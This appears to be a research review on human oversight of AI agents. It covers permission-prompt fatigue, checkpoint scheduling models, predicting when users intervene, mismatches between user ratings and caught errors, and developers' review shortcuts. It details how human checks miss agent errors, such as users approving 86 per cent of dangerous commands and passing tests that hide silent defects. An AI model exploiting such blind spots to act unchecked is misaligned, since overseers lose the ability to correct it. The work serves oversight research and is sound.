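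The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

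The decline fits fatigue, but fatigue does not explain most of the failures, because five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they had less reason to read the prompts than developers working on their own projects. It is unclear from the account whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random. If it was not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and the drop from 17 to 5 per cent would partly reflect differences between testers.

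Anthropic also cites an approval rate of 97 per cent for permission prompts in everyday use, compared with 61 per cent for plans, as a sign that users click through prompts by reflex. This is weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were harmless. Plans also give users more to disagree with, such as the choice of method.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking the logs for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that do not rise when the agent's actions become more complex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. But faster or rarer checks can also reflect skill. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users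 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual.

A researcher can tell skill from fatigue by planting one error per participant at a randomly chosen point, for instance after 5, 25 or 50 prompts. If review times fall and the catch rate holds, users have learned to read the prompts quickly, but if both fall, they have stopped reading.

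### The confirm, diagnose, correct and redo pattern

Fewer checks would reduce fatigue but let errors spread before anyone looks. Zhou and colleagues tried to find the checking schedule that wastes the least time. They began with a formative study, a small study meant to inform a design. Eight people each did five tasks with existing agents, such as booking a trip, filling a shopping basket and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

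Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the result was so far from what they wanted that the whole run was a waste of time. Checking every step was no better, and another participant said of that, "I'd rather do it myself."

Participants first checked whether the final screenshot matched what they had asked for. If it didn't, they usually diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, corrected the agent at the first wrong step, and waited while it redid everything from there. They checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and made a correction in 33. In two of the spreadsheet trials, participants downloaded the file and fixed it themselves because the mistakes were small.

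In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two involved hotel choices, where it was unclear whether picking a slightly more expensive room with better transport was a mistake. In the other three, from a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first wrong step, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to fix the problem later.

Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a model. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes at step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

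T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could have occurred, and V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. Suppose the user has verified step 2, the next check is at step 5, and the agent went wrong at step 4. At step 5 she sees that something is wrong, inspects steps 3 and 4, explains the mistake, and waits while the agent repeats steps 4 and 5. The formula leaves out the first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule. An algorithm starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

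The model rests on four stated assumptions:

- results are clearly right or wrong,
- the user does not know the task well and so reviews the steps in order,
- an error affects the steps that follow, and
- once the user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct.

It also assumes that a user who checks a step judges it correctly, although participants in the formative study missed errors in one trial out of eight. It measures only time, so a lost deposit or a deleted file counts for no more than the seconds the agent needs to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

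### What the test with 48 people found

In the main experiment, the scheduled checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. They saved 17 per cent of the time for shopping, 7 per cent for image editing and 16 per cent for the cooking game. They cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came midway, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference.

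Most of the time saved was time the agent spent running. Across both conditions, the agent's execution took 78 per cent of the time, confirmation 13 per cent and diagnosis 9 per cent. With checkpoints, diagnosis time fell by 17 per cent, or only about four seconds per task, and redoing time fell by 22 per cent, but participants spent longer on confirmation. If the 22 per cent refers to all of the agent's running time, the reading that fits the totals, participants spent about 17 seconds more per task on confirmation. The checkpoints would then have required roughly 12 seconds of extra attention from each participant per task and saved them nearly 50 seconds of waiting.

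Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the user does while she waits. Participants in the experiment looked at a page that said the agent was working, so they gained nothing by waiting and had no other work for a checkpoint to interrupt. This may be why 77 per cent disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow. For a user who is answering e-mail, one interruption may matter more than 50 seconds of the agent's time.

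The result also depends on how often the agent fails. The schedules were calculated for an agent that got 87.5 per cent of steps right in the 8-step shopping task, 91 per cent in the 12-step image-editing task and 93 per cent in the 16-step cooking game. At those rates, only about a third of runs are free of error. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70 per cent of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99 per cent right. A product team that copied this study's schedule for a much more reliable agent would ask users to check too often.

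Zhou and colleagues also simulated checkpoints at random steps, with 5,000 runs for each frequency. Very few or very many checks made the task slow, and their schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. The small gap suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact position, at least when every step is equally likely to fail. The simulations use the same assumptions as the model, so they test only the schedule.

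### A simpler model and its limits

A simplified model, invented here as an illustration, makes the trade-off easy to calculate. An agent takes n steps of s seconds each. After every k steps, the user spends c seconds checking that segment, and if it contains an error the agent redoes the whole segment. Each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt at a segment takes ks + c seconds and succeeds with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − p)^k attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected time is

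E = (n/k)(ks + c)/(1 − p)^k

For 30 steps of 20 seconds, a check of 15 seconds and an error probability of 5 per cent per step, this gives:

| Steps between checks | Expected time for the task | Part of it that the user spends checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 s | 474 s |
| 3 | 875 s | 175 s |
| 5 | 892 s | 116 s |
| 10 | 1,077 s | 75 s |
| 30 | 2,865 s | 70 s |

Checking every three steps is the fastest of these. With a single check at the end, only 21 per cent of attempts succeed, and the agent has to start over after each failure. Checking every five steps takes just 17 seconds longer in total than checking every three, and it cuts the user's checking time by a third. If her attention matters more than the agent's running time, five is better.

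Including the time lost to interruption has a similar effect. If the user also needs 30 seconds after each check to get back into her e-mail, every check takes 45 seconds instead of 15. The best interval then rises to six steps, for a total of 1,122 seconds, compared with 1,225 for a check every three. Researchers who left out this recovery time would recommend interrupting people twice as often as they should.

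So far the user has caught every error. Suppose instead that each check catches a faulty segment with probability d and never rejects a correct one. The share of finished runs without any error is then

[(1 − p)^k / (1 − d(1 − (1 − p)^k))]^(n/k)

| Faulty segments caught per check | Steps between checks | Finished runs without error | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 100% | 875 s |
| 90% | 3 | 85% | 860 s |
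| 60% | 3 | 53% | 820 s |
| 60% | 1 | 54% | 1,082 s |
| 60% | 30 | 41% | 1,163 s |

Better timing cannot make up for users who do not understand what they are checking. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, only about 53 per cent of finished runs are free of error with ten scheduled checks, one every three steps. Checking after every step raises this to just 54 per cent and takes over four minutes longer. With the original ten checks and a catch rate of 90 per cent, 85 per cent of runs are free of error.

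The table also shows why measuring only time is misleading. The task takes 55 seconds less when users miss 40 per cent of the faulty segments, because the agent never redoes those segments. The task would take the least time with an interface that led users to approve everything.

The illustration assumes that each check is the last chance to catch an error in its segment. In practice, a user may notice at the checkout an error she missed on the product page, which would make the true figures better, but fatigue would make them worse. If asking after every step lowered the catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent, only 39 per cent of finished runs would be free of error, a smaller share than with a third as many checks.

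### Predicting when users intervene

An agent on a fixed schedule asks the user at step 6 whether or not anything has happened. It could instead ask when the user seems likely to want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* tested this with CowCorpus, a collection of 400 runs in which 20 people each did 20 web tasks with a browser agent. Half the tasks were standard, and the participants chose the other half. Participants intervened to correct errors, add preferences they had not stated at first, or help with things the agent could not handle, such as awkward menus.

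The researchers trained two language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. Training raised step accuracy, the share of steps predicted correctly, by 61.4 percentage points for one model and 63.4 for the other. The better model reached 85.3 per cent, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention, because users let the agent continue at 85.3 per cent of the steps. The published rates fit a test set of 251 steps with 37 interventions. If that was the test set, the better model predicted eight of the 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms.

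Accuracy is a poor measure for such rare events, so the paper adds a Perfect Timing Score. For each real intervention it is

PTS = σ(I − 0.2 × Σd²)/σ(1)

where I is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, d is the distance in steps of each earlier false alarm, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A perfect prediction scores 1. With a false alarm two steps earlier, it scores 0.75, and with one five steps earlier, 0.02. The best trained model averaged 0.30, only just ahead of an untrained commercial model at 0.29. As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never asks, whereas the paper lists 0, so the researchers must have applied some further rule to missed interventions.

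They then built the predictions into a browser agent that asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Four of the original 20 participants returned to test it. Their ratings, averaged over six questions on matters such as control, effort and speed, were 26.5 per cent higher than for the earlier agent. The paper's abstract reports a 36.8 per cent rise in rated usefulness, which does not match this account. The people who returned may have been those who liked the first version, and they had already practised with it. The ratings suggest that a few users welcomed fewer interruptions, but do not show that they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

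### When users should intervene

The models in CowCorpus learned from what users did. If a user overlooks the wrong charger, the data record that the agent was right to continue, and a model that predicted her behaviour perfectly would let the agent buy it. The only errors it would ask her about are the ones she would notice anyway. The researchers left the "hands-off" users out of the training data because those users hardly ever intervened. This makes sense for predicting behaviour, but an agent makes mistakes for them too, and nobody else is catching those mistakes.

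The timing score has the same limitation. An agent gets full marks for asking at the step where the user intervened, even if it had already paid, and loses marks for asking two steps earlier, when the user would have had more opportunity to intervene. Predicting what users do is still useful for questions of taste, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, where the reason to ask is that the user wants to step in.

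To find out when users should intervene, someone other than the user has to label the steps. In the charger study, the researcher knows where the agent substituted the 45-watt model and when it paid, so she can score a system on whether it asks between those two moments. She can then work out whether a question is worth its cost. It is if

p × d × L > cost of asking

where p is the probability that something is wrong at that point, d the probability that the user will recognise it when asked, and L the loss that she would avoid.

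Suppose one purchase in fifty is wrong, the user recognises 60 per cent of wrong purchases when asked, and a mistake costs her 40 dollars because the shop doesn't accept returns. Asking her before payment is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.48 dollars. If the question takes 45 seconds of her time, including getting back to her e-mail, and she values that time at 24 dollars an hour, it costs 0.30 dollars, so the agent should ask. If the shop accepted returns and a mistake cost only five dollars in postage, the question would be worth 0.06 dollars and the agent should pay without asking. But if the agent has replaced a sold-out item, the chance of a mistake may be one in two. The question is then worth 12 dollars without returns and 1.50 dollars with them, so the agent should ask in both cases.

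If the user recognises only 13.6 per cent of wrong purchases, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the routine question before payment is worth 0.11 dollars, less than it costs. Asking more often would add to the loss. A prompt that states "45 W instead of 65 W, no returns" could make her more likely to recognise the mistake and so raise the value of asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that permission prompts for coding agents show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation where it can't.

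## Comparing users' ratings with what they caught

Users who miss an error may rate the agent higher than users who catch it. Researchers who collect both ratings and catch rates therefore need to know which opinion each rating measures and why it might not match what users caught.

### What each kind of rating can show

Questionnaires often combine several opinions in one score, although each opinion is about something different and needs a different check.

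| Rating | A question for the charger study | What the answer can show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Would you use this agent again? | Whether she is inclined to keep using it | See whether she does |
| Trust | Would you let it buy a charger while you were out? | How far she expects to rely on it | See whether trust drops when the agent makes more errors |
| Confidence | How sure are you that this is the right charger? | How certain she is of one verdict | Compare the verdict with the truth |
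| Sense of control | Could you have stopped the purchase? | Whether she knows of a control and believes it works | Ask her to stop the agent on a signal, and time it |
| Perceived thoroughness | How carefully did you check the purchase? | Whether she checked more or less than she usually does | Log what she opened and compared |

Trust is the easiest of these ratings to misread, because higher trust is not always better. If an agent gets half its purchases wrong, a good interface should lower users' trust in it.

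A confidence rating has to measure how sure users are of their own verdict, rather than how sure the agent sounds. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated how confident an AI seemed in its answers in a placement task and how likely it was to be correct. The AI seemed almost as confident in the condition with a visible board (83.3 out of 100) as in the generic condition (85.5), but people rated it less likely to be correct (53.7, compared with 77.6).

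Home-made questionnaires can also be unreliable, meaning that their questions do not consistently measure the same thing. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) analysed the raw data of 73 studies of software and other interactive systems. Six of the 20 home-made satisfaction questionnaires fell below the usual minimum for reliability, while all the standard ones met it.

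### Confident programmers and silent defects

The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues compares ratings with performance most closely. It separates perceived oversight (how confident and thorough people say they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check the agent's work) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Each of the 36 participants received correct, silently flawed and visibly failing code twice, and rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after every task.

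The study has outcomes for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants went beyond the required automatic check in 65 of them, examined a risk relevant to the task in 40, produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 and recognised the defect in 30. They fixed the defect in 28 tasks, including 26 of those 30 and two where they fixed it without going through all these steps. The other 43 defects went unfixed for different reasons.

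| Where the checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| The participant produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task shows why general checks failed so often. The agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. One researcher sorted all the participants' messages to the agent by type of check. A second sorted about a quarter of them and agreed with the first on 75 per cent of those,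 so the exact numbers at each stage are less certain than the number of defects fixed.

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent). People who rate everything highly will also do so when they fail, so these ratings should be compared with those for successes. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 for defects that participants fixed and 4.12 for those they did not, and in the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence was therefore a poor indicator of who had succeeded. It also barely changed after participants saw their first-round results, even though some said those results had made them check more carefully.

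Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Participants who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Perceived thoroughness was more informative, but only for comparing the same person's tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. Across people, the ratings had no reliable link with time spent or tests run, since people may use the scale differently. The finding is also weaker because participants gave the rating after the task, when having found a defect gave them good reason to think they had been thorough. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others,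 but the longer time includes the repair.

The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure. The better results right after a visible failure are only suggestive, because the 11 tasks used for comparison came from six people.

Confidence also failed to track accuracy in a larger experiment without an agent. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, short statements of what a piece of code must do. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, but their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. With incorrect assertions as the signal, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.6.

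Some participants also saw a comment explaining the assertion. Poor comments raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment, but participants were less accurate with them than with good comments. A researcher who asked only about confidence would have chosen poor comments over none. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new interface, which suggests the same problem.

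### Why ratings and performance diverge

Users cannot lower their ratings for errors they never saw, and this alone can make a worse interface look better. In an invented example, forty people use each of two interfaces, the agent buys the wrong charger every time, and everyone rates the agent from 1 to 7 before the parcel arrives.

| | Caught the error | Missed the error | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
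| Interface A | 24 people, mean rating 4.4 | 16 people, mean rating 5.4 | 4.80 |
| Interface B | 14 people, mean rating 4.4 | 26 people, mean rating 5.4 | 5.05 |

Among people who caught the error, both interfaces get the same rating, and the same is true among people who missed it. B has the higher average only because people who missed the error gave higher ratings, and more of B's users missed it. Splitting the ratings this way reveals the problem but does not fully correct for it, since the people who catch an error with one interface may differ from those who catch it with the other.

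Users also feel every interruption but never experience the harm that an interruption prevented. If one purchase in fifty is wrong and the user recognises 60 per cent of wrong purchases when asked, an agent that asks before every purchase has to ask about 83 times to prevent one mistake. The user remembers dozens of needless questions but cannot know how much trouble the one prevented mistake would have caused.

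Users' ratings mainly reflect the runs in which the agent was right, because those make up most of their experience. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how this can reverse the ranking of designs. It analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Some worked without AI, others saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to request it. The AI was right three times out of four.

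| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

People preferred having the AI, and it helped them overall. But on the questions where it was wrong, they did far better without it. The designs that prompted thinking recovered part of that loss. People rated them slightly lower than the plain explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, while people who found the task difficult were better at picking the right ingredient on those questions. Removing everything that users find demanding might therefore remove what makes them notice errors.

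Users can also misjudge which kind of help works. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. One group had to look for assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental workload, but users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Users in the charger study might likewise prefer a question about the agent's strategy because it is more interesting, even if a question about watts would save them money.

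### When ratings and performance agree

Long before AI agents, researchers debated whether people prefer the systems they perform best with. Bailey (1993), in *Performance vs. Preference*, reviewed studies in which people performed well with systems they disliked, or badly with systems they liked. He recommended treating performance and preference as separate goals and testing performance directly. Nielsen and Levy drew a more hopeful conclusion from 57 studies. According to Hornbæk and Law's account of that work, people preferred the system they performed better with in about three quarters of cases.

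Hornbæk and Law's meta-analysis helps to reconcile these views. In 86 per cent of the 39 studies that measured both success and satisfaction, more successful users also tended to be more satisfied. But the average correlation was only 0.164, so either measure explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Error rates were about 13 per cent for preferred interfaces and 18 per cent for the rest. Users therefore often prefer the better interface, but their preference is a very poor guide to whether a particular user succeeded. Asking users how well they had done was no more reliable. In the six studies that did so, the average correlation with actual success was 0.22, which was not distinguishable from zero.

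Slower work correlated more strongly with mistakes made along the way (0.441) than with mistakes in the final result (0.155). A user notices when she has to click again, but a wrong result may not slow her down. In most of these studies, people operated the software themselves, which probably gave them more signs of trouble than they would get from an agent that works alone.

Users' ratings also depend on when they are asked. In *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (Raghavan and Perlman, 2000), people looked up answers in online and paper documents, with and without links. The confidence ratings they gave as they worked were higher for correct answers. But after the session, they rated the linked paper documents higher for speed than the unlinked ones (4.7 against 4.3), although the linked ones had taken them longer (121 seconds per question against 105). Confidence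 ratings may have worked here because finding a fact in a document is itself a sign of success. Users get no such sign from a silent defect, which would explain why immediate confidence ratings failed in the coding study.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more recent case in which users' ratings agreed with how often they caught errors. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predicted probability recovered from the error 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for people who saw explanations written by a language model. The probability display also had the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. However, only the clarity ratings differed significantly between displays. Ratings for understanding and trust did not, and neither did overall accuracy.

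Ratings are most likely to agree with performance when users learn the consequences before rating. In the charger study, the researcher could ask for ratings before and after telling participants what the agent bought. The first rating is closer to how a user at home feels before the parcel arrives. A large drop in the second suggests that participants liked the interface because it kept them unaware of the error.

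### An experiment on the timing of help

Ratings can also differ when performance does not. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles about freeing a red car from a traffic jam. One third had no AI. Another third could press a button to have the AI make some moves. The rest set a timer in advance, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. Participants started each puzzle with three dollars and lost a cent every second and five cents for every AI move. Their bonus was the average amount they had left per puzzle.

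The button and timer groups made similar progress on the puzzles and kept similar amounts of money. On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 and the button group at 4.1. The groups rated the quality and sufficiency of the help at 4.8 and 3.8, respectively. Neither difference was significant before adjustment (p = 0.097 and 0.063). Both became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or for their progress on the puzzles, but not when they adjusted for the money left.

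These adjustments make the result less certain than it looks. The button or timer may have affected how much help people got and how much progress they made, since both came after people were assigned to a group. If so, adjusting for them can create a difference as well as reveal one. The study also made 15 adjusted comparisons, of which four were significant. The result suggests only that people may like help better when they have set the conditions for it in advance.

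The participants' comments show that users can also rate an AI lower for errors it did not make. The AI used a search method that always finds the shortest solution, but eight people doubted its usefulness and said some moves seemed random or pointless. Another suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. In a study of agents, a low trust rating may likewise mean that the user did not understand a correct action.

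The AI in this study helped participants with a game they were playing themselves, and they had no AI mistakes to catch, so the study cannot show whether a timer would improve oversight. It does suggest a test with the charger in which half the participants decide before the run when the agent should check with them, for example "whenever you replace an item", and the other half get the same checkpoints without choosing them. Any difference in ratings would come from the choice, and the researcher could also see whether catch rates differ.

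### The case for preference

Whether users like an interface matters because they can switch it off if they don't. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, people said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Several did so knowingly, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such users would quickly switch off an interface that made them check every purchase, much as many people click "Always Allow" to stop permission prompts.

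Suppose users catch 80 per cent of errors when a strict interface is on, but keep it on for only 40 per cent of purchases. With a milder interface, they catch 55 per cent and keep it on for 90 per cent. If errors are equally common whether or not the interface is on, and users catch none without it, they catch 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 per cent of all errors with the strict interface and 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5 per cent with the milder one. The strict interface would therefore perform better in a laboratory test where it is always on, even though users would catch fewer errors with it at home.

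The ranking depends on what happens when the interface is off. If u is the share of purchases with the interface on, and users catch a share a of errors with it and b without it, then

share of all errors caught = u × a + (1 − u) × b

If users catch 20 per cent of errors unaided, they catch 44 per cent overall with the strict interface and 51.5 per cent with the milder one. Above 35 per cent unaided, users again catch more with the strict interface. The result also depends on which purchases users leave unprotected. If they turn the strict interface on whenever a shop accepts no returns, the 40 per cent of purchases it covers might include 80 per cent of the costly errors. The strict interface would then catch 64 per cent of all costly errors.

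A rating is only weak evidence of how long users will keep an interface on. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people often gave quality and personal style as reasons for wanting or refusing help with e-mails, but these reasons did not predict which e-mails they preferred help with. The paper suggests that people give reasons that sound professional. Similarly, a user may tell a researcher that she values careful checks and then turn them off. A better test is to let participants turn the interface off for the last few purchases of the session and record whether they do, although a few minutes in a laboratory are still a poor substitute for months of use at home.

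Users don't always dislike being asked. In the checkpoint experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end.

Users' preferences also matter for their own sake. In the charger purchase, the user is spending her own time and money. If a mistake costs five dollars in postage, she may reasonably choose a pleasant interface with which she catches fewer errors, as long as she knows what she is giving up. This argument is weaker when someone else bears the loss, such as a colleague whose files the agent deletes.

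### Reporting ratings and performance together

A report should show users' ratings beside their results, which the ratings might otherwise obscure. For each interface, it should give the share of faulty runs that users corrected in time, the share of sound runs they stopped needlessly, and separate scores for liking, trust and sense of control. It should also report confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts. "79 per cent of those who missed the error were confident" is hard to interpret without knowing what share of those who caught it were just as confident.

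*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* defines two simple differences that fit well in such a report:

rating discrimination = mean rating of correctness when the AI is right − mean rating when it is wrong

action discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose users rate the likelihood that a purchase is correct at 82 out of 100 when it is correct and 78 when it is wrong, but accept 95 per cent of correct purchases and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Their ratings differ by only 4 points (rating discrimination), while their acceptance rates differ by 35 percentage points (action discrimination). These users protect themselves much better than you would expect from their ratings. If the ratings differed by 35 points and the acceptance rates by 4, users would have sensed the problem but let the purchase go through anyway, and the researcher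 should look for a missing control or a lack of motivation.

Hornbæk and Law recommend that studies report the correlations between their measures. They also warn that a single usability score loses important information. If an agent spends money, high ratings for liking could offset wrong purchases in a combined score. When each person judges several runs, the correlation within each person is worth reporting separately, because perceived thoroughness was informative only within each person.

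When ratings and performance conflict, the researcher should first check how certain each result is. Every participant gives a rating, but only faulty runs produce a catch or a miss, so a study can easily find a clear difference in ratings but an unclear one in catches. If 20 of 40 people catch the error with the first interface and 26 of 40 with the second, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 36 percentage points. If people prefer the first interface, choosing it because "performance did not differ" risks giving up a large improvement that the study was too small to confirm.

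If users like an interface but miss errors when using it, the researcher should not recommend it as a safeguard. Asking users to rate it again after revealing the errors will show whether they still like it. If users catch errors with an interface but dislike it, the separate scores and the interviews may show why. Raghavan and Perlman advise explaining the benefits of the more effective design and looking for ways to make it more appealing. For example, a designer might replace ten routine questions with one about the substituted charger. The researcher then needs to test catch rates with the new version, because the part users disliked may have prompted them to check the agent's actions.

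Teams benefit from choosing a decision rule before they collect data. For purchases that cannot be returned, a team could require that users correct at least 70 per cent of planted errors in time and needlessly cancel no more than 5 per cent of correct purchases, and then choose the interface users like most among those that pass. If none passes, user oversight is not enough to justify letting the agent make such purchases. For purchases that are easy to undo, the team could set a lower requirement and give more weight to what users prefer.

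## Checking laboratory results against everyday use

Suppose a laboratory study finds that 60 per cent of users stop an agent before it buys the wrong charger. These users sat in front of one agent for two minutes and knew that someone would ask them about it. At home, the same people might start the agent, set a second one to book a train and go back to their e-mail. To judge whether the 60 per cent would hold at home, a researcher has to work out which of these differences affect the figure and whether they raise or lower it.

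| Condition | Typical laboratory study | Everyday use | The laboratory catch rate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | Minutes | Seconds to hours | Too high for long runs |
| Number of agents | One | Sometimes several | Too high |
| Other work | None, or a task from the researcher | The user's own work | Too high |
| Reason to check | The researcher asks for a judgement | The user has to think of it | Too high |
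| Knowledge of the goal | The brief names what matters | The user knows what she wants but may forget a detail | Too high or too low |
| Stakes | Usually none | The user's money, files or reputation | Too low |

The difference between two interfaces' catch rates may carry over to everyday use better than either rate alone, because many of these conditions affect both interfaces. But if an interface helps only people who open an evidence panel, and everyone in the laboratory opens it, the advantage could disappear if few people open it at home. A useful first check is therefore whether everyday users do whatever produced the benefit in the study.

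### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Sixteen of the developers used agents several times a week. They described four forms of oversight work.

Control beforehand means setting limits before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. In joint planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They found it hard to predict how much detail the agent needed.

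Developers rarely monitored agents live. They glanced at the log or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. One reported having to stop the agent, change the prompt and start again because redirecting it did not get it back on track. A scripted agent that immediately obeys "not that one" may therefore make interventions look more effective than they are in practice.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. After each correction, developers had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. They used four shortcuts to save effort, none of which would catch the wrong charger.

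| Shortcut | Why it would miss the wrong charger |
|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | The plan names the 65-watt model, and the agent switched later |
| Treating passed tests as proof | A test for a completed order passes |
| Skimming the output for anything odd | "Added charger to basket" looks normal |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A user who knows nothing about wattage accepts its choice |

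One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the two agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same misleading product page may well choose the same wrong charger.

Similar shortcuts accounted for most of the silent defects that participants left unfixed in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Because these habits appeared in both settings, there is good reason to expect developers to miss silent defects at work too.

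The claim that people rarely watch agents live is less certain. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users, and ten said they often watched live. Dhanorkar and Passi suspect that the developers they studied watched so little because the tasks they delegated were small and finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all 17 described their habits from memory.

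### Errors behind a correct result

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. The team discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

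The project's lead researcher described another error that is hard to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

A user study that scores only the final result would count the one-fly run as correct and record a false alarm for any participant who objected to it. Similarly, the agent in the charger study might pick the first charger on the page without reading the wattage and happen to get 65 watts. That purchase would be fine, but the next one might not be. If people will use an agent repeatedly, the researcher should score its method separately from its result.

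Passi and Singh describe four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. They argue that intervention depends on the other three, and that the builders of the systems they observed tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation. In the laboratory, participants in the charger study learn about the agent from practice runs, sit in front of its trace and have a stop button that the researcher has tested, but a user at home may lack any of these.

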